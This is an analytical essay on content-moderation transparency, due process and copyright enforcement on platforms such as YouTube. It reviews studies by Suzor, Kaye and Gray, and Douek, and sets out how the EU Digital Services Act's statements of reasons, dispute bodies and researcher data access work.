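Suzor, Myers West and colleagues (2019) argued in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* that people need to know which of their posts broke a rule, how the platform found it, who decided and why. They compared this with the legal tradition of giving public reasons, which helps prevent arbitrary decisions. They also argued that totals can't show whether decisions are good.

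Kaye and Gray (2021) warned that when copyright claimants can use their discretion without independent oversight, the risk of abuse is potentially quite high.

### What moderated users did not know

Suzor and colleagues based their recommendations on 380 reports from people whose posts a platform had removed or whose accounts it had suspended. They submitted the reports between November 2015 and August 2017 to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy site that collects such complaints. Two of the paper's four authors had helped develop the site. Most of the reports concerned Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The paper covers moderation in general.

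Of the 380 users, 108 were unsure what content had triggered the action against them. Only 190 were confident that they understood what the platform had done. The owner of one Australian Facebook page learned that a post on it contained "malicious or misleading content", but not which post. The owner offered to delete the post, but Facebook never identified it and refused to restore the page.

The researchers counted 214 users who came up with their own theories about the platform's motives, and 96 who suspected political bias. One conservative user blamed young staff steeped in identity politics, while another user suspected male moderators hostile to feminists. Either might have been right about a particular moderator, but neither had any way to check.

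These users chose to report, and the researchers acknowledge that they were probably more aggrieved than most, so we can't use the 108 to estimate how common such confusion is among everyone whose posts platforms remove. The recommendations depend less on that number than on what information was missing, because a notice that doesn't identify the offending post is inadequate even if few people receive one.

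### Notice, reasons and data

Suzor and colleagues want every notice to include a link to the removed content or a long enough extract from it, in a form the user can still find later. The notice should also name the rule and explain how the platform identified the content. They also want platforms to publish their moderators' training materials and general information about who the moderators are, but not to reveal who made a particular decision.

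It is harder to decide how much platforms should reveal about complainants, because due process normally entitles people to know their accuser, but identifying the accuser can put them in danger. The internet company Cloudflare once passed on the identities of people who had reported hate speech on a neo-Nazi website, and others used the information to harass them. Suzor and colleagues leave open what platforms should do in such cases, but they see much less risk in disclosing that a complaint came from a government or that the platform's own software found the post.

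Disclosing who made a complaint may be easier to justify for copyright claims, because the uploader needs to know who is asserting ownership to check the assertion or negotiate. TheFatRat, a music producer in Kaye and Gray's study, could find no way to contact a channel that had claimed a video of the producer's own music. Disclosure may put the uploader most at risk, because filing a counter-notification requires giving the claimant a name and address.

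The most important demand for researchers is disaggregated data, meaning records of individual decisions. If detailed enough, these records would let researchers compare how a platform treats different groups or see what changes after it rewrites a rule. Suzor and colleagues want access broad enough to answer questions that can't be specified in advance. Gray and Suzor had to assemble such a dataset themselves from YouTube's public notices.

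Suzor and colleagues say that more disclosure might reduce accountability, because a company can use transparency as "theater", publishing regular reports to look open while it avoids regulation with real penalties. They propose directing information to people who can use it, such as academics, journalists and civil-society groups. This leaves open who could force a platform to change once those people had found a problem.

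### The Santa Clara Principles

Suzor and his co-authors had already helped put some of these demands into the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 declaration by academics and civil-society groups. The declaration drew partly on early findings from the 380 reports. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarises the original text, under which companies should publish the numbers of removals and suspensions and give affected users clear notice and a chance to appeal.

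A wider coalition developed a second edition of the Santa Clara Principles in 2020 and 2021. The new edition asks platforms to disclose much more about automation, including how accurate their automated processes are, what criteria those processes use and how often users win appeals against them. It also says that whoever reviews an appeal should not have been involved in the original decision.

Google is one of twelve major companies that have endorsed the Principles, but Content ID doesn't meet their standard for appeals, since the rightsholder that made a claim also decides the dispute. YouTube might reply that the standard doesn't apply, since the Principles cover action a company takes to enforce its own rules, and a Content ID claim is a rightsholder's assertion about its property.

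### What creators say about copyright enforcement

Kaye and Gray studied how video creators see this system. In late 2019 they searched YouTube for "copyright", "copyright claim", "copyright strike" and "DMCA". They found 213 videos and kept 144, all in English and published between 2017 and 2019 by creators rather than institutions.

Two researchers developed the coding categories from 20 of these videos and then each coded the 20 separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69. Kappa adjusts for agreement by luck:

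κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two researchers would have agreed half the time by chance, 0.69 means they agreed about 85% of the time. That is satisfactory, but they tested the categories on the same videos they had used to create them, which probably made agreement easier. One researcher coded the other 124 videos alone.

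The creators objected mostly to YouTube's copyright enforcement, not to copyright itself. In 83 of the videos, the creator expressed a view on the enforcement, and 75 of those views were negative. Only 29 creators expressed a view on copyright law in general, and they were about evenly split.

False claims were the most common specific complaint, alleged in 57 videos. One creator reported receiving a manual claim after merely saying the title "Bohemian Rhapsody", and another described a claimant who demanded $50 to release a claim. In 25 videos, creators complained of a lack of due process, and in 24 they saw no point in disputing a claim because the claimant would decide the dispute.

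The search terms favoured this kind of video. "Copyright strike" and "copyright claim" produced 71 of the 144 videos, and a search for "copyright strike" will mostly find people who are unhappy about receiving one. Creators who accept a correct claim, or win a dispute easily, have little reason to make a video about it. The figure of 75 out of 83 therefore doesn't show how creators in general feel.

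Kaye and Gray's study doesn't show how many claims were wrong. They did not assess the creators' legal knowledge, and some claims the creators called false may have been valid. Experiments with known works provide much better evidence of wrongful claims.

But creators' beliefs affect what they make. Kaye and Gray found that creators typically responded to the risk by editing their videos and, where possible, avoiding copyrighted works altogether, even when the law might have allowed the use. Some described ways to evade detection, and a few advised others not to rely on YouTube's advertising revenue.

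Creators' complaints also seem to have had some effect. YouTube began to provide clearer information in 2019, after creators had asked it to show exactly which part of a video a copyright claim covered.

A later study suggests that creators are especially unhappy with claims made by people. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, analysed 135 complaint videos from 2019 to 2023. Creators criticised abuse of the manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, although Content ID accounted for 98% of all claims. This sample also consists of creators with grievances, but that doesn't obviously explain why they complained more about manual tools. One likely reason is that a removal request can put a strike on the channel, while a Content ID claim by itself does not.

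### Can individual appeals make a mass system accountable?

Courts protect speech by giving each person notice, reasons and a hearing, and reformers have tried to make platforms do the same. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) argued that these protections can't make platforms accountable. Douek called the result "accountability theatre" because a platform's most important choices come before any individual case.

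Douek set out the reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*. Mistakes are inevitable at such a scale, so a platform has to choose whether to err towards removing too much or too little. Appeals are a poor guide to that choice because they come from an unrepresentative group. The Oversight Board, of which Suzor is now a member, had received 20 appeals from people whose own posts had been removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's post removed. Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

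Douek would rather regulate how platforms design their systems. For example, a platform could separate the staff who enforce its rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. It could also publish annual moderation plans and submit to audits.

Uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of Content ID claims, so the dispute process doesn't cover the rest. YouTube's decision about which companies may submit reference files affects far more videos than any appeal. Checking those files properly could prevent mistakes such as the false claims on NASA's footage, without anyone having to dispute them.

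Suzor and colleagues emphasize notices, but they agree with some of this. They wrote in 2019 that neither explanations of individual decisions nor totals were enough to make a moderation system understandable. Douek told Hendrix that after reading many transparency reports, "I'm none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforces its rules. Douek also supports giving independent researchers more data.

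Suzor and colleagues disagree with Douek about due process. Douek argues that more notices and human appeals would be expensive and slow, and that there is no evidence they would make decisions more accurate. Suzor and colleagues want due process for users and argue that platforms don't have to choose between it and efficiency, because improvements such as adding a link to a notice cost little. Their argument is convincing for notices but less so for appeals, which people have to review.

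Copyright gives a stronger reason to keep individual appeals, because the uploader may have a licence, or a reason for using a clip, that the system's designers could not know about. An audit might show that 2% of blocks were wrong without identifying the videos that YouTube should restore.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, also rejected the choice between systems and individuals. Klonick, whose work Douek had criticised, argued that individual decisions are essential parts of any moderation system and that Douek's framing threatened hard-won protections for users. Klonick also argued that earlier scholars had already studied moderation as a system, citing a 2019 book by Suzor as one example. The two approaches are compatible in principle, but a platform with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

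### What EU law now requires

The EU's Digital Services Act combines both approaches. The coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles has asked states not to turn the principles directly into law, but the Act makes several similar demands binding. The largest platforms, including YouTube, can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

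Kaye and Gray worried that an early version of the Act might make platforms treat every user's flag as notice of illegal content. They feared that platforms would then remove posts automatically and that abusive complaints would increase. They wanted any such system to include transparency and due process.

The Digital Services Act largely provides the notice that Suzor and colleagues asked for. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a platform that removes or restricts content must send the user a "statement of reasons" with the legal or contractual ground for its decision. It is unclear from this description how far the duty covers Content ID claims that leave a video up and redirect its revenue.

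Platforms also have to send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. In August 2026, the front page of the *DSA Transparency Database* showed over 3.7 billion statements from the previous six months, or about 20 million a day. They came from 365 platforms, and 42% of the decisions were fully automated.

These are records of individual decisions, which Suzor and colleagues had long wanted, but they have serious limits. The most common reason given is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which explains very little. Online shops also account for much of the volume. According to the dashboard *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

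The bigger problem is that the public statements are anonymised and give the platform's own account of its decision. Researchers can count the reasons, but they would need to see the video to judge whether a removal was right. Gray and Suzor could compare films with gameplay only because they had collected each video's title and description.

Platforms must also report the error rates of their automated moderation. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the common format their reports have followed since February 2026, with figures by type of content, country and month. An error rate comes closer to measuring quality than a count of removals does, but the platforms still measure it themselves.

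Users have gained better ways to challenge decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If platforms had made decisions throughout those two years at the rate the database showed in August, the reversals would be about 0.3% of the total. They still affected a very large number of posts and accounts, though Douek could point to how small the share is.

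People can also take a case to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, though people with weak cases may be less likely to apply. One such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about YouTube, according to its *Transparenzbericht* (2026). If such a body ruled on disputed copyright claims, it would provide the independent oversight that Kaye and Gray found missing.

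The largest platforms must also assess their systemic risks and undergo an independent audit every year, which is closer to Douek's approach. Google covers all its designated services, from Maps to YouTube, in a single risk assessment. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the platforms' reports as long and often hard to understand. Their outlet has built an AI search tool to help people read them.

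The demand for researcher access is the furthest from being met. Independent research has become harder since Suzor and colleagues wrote. Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026).

The Act now lets researchers apply to national regulators for "vetted" status, which entitles them to internal data from the largest platforms. They must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge. A study of copyright enforcement could probably qualify, because systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights.

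It is less certain what they would receive, because the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word to mean aggregated, predefined datasets. Suzor and colleagues had asked for detailed records because aggregated figures were inadequate. The researcher Katrin Weller discussed the access rules at a conference in September 2026, and Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summed them up as helpful but "not a perfect solution".
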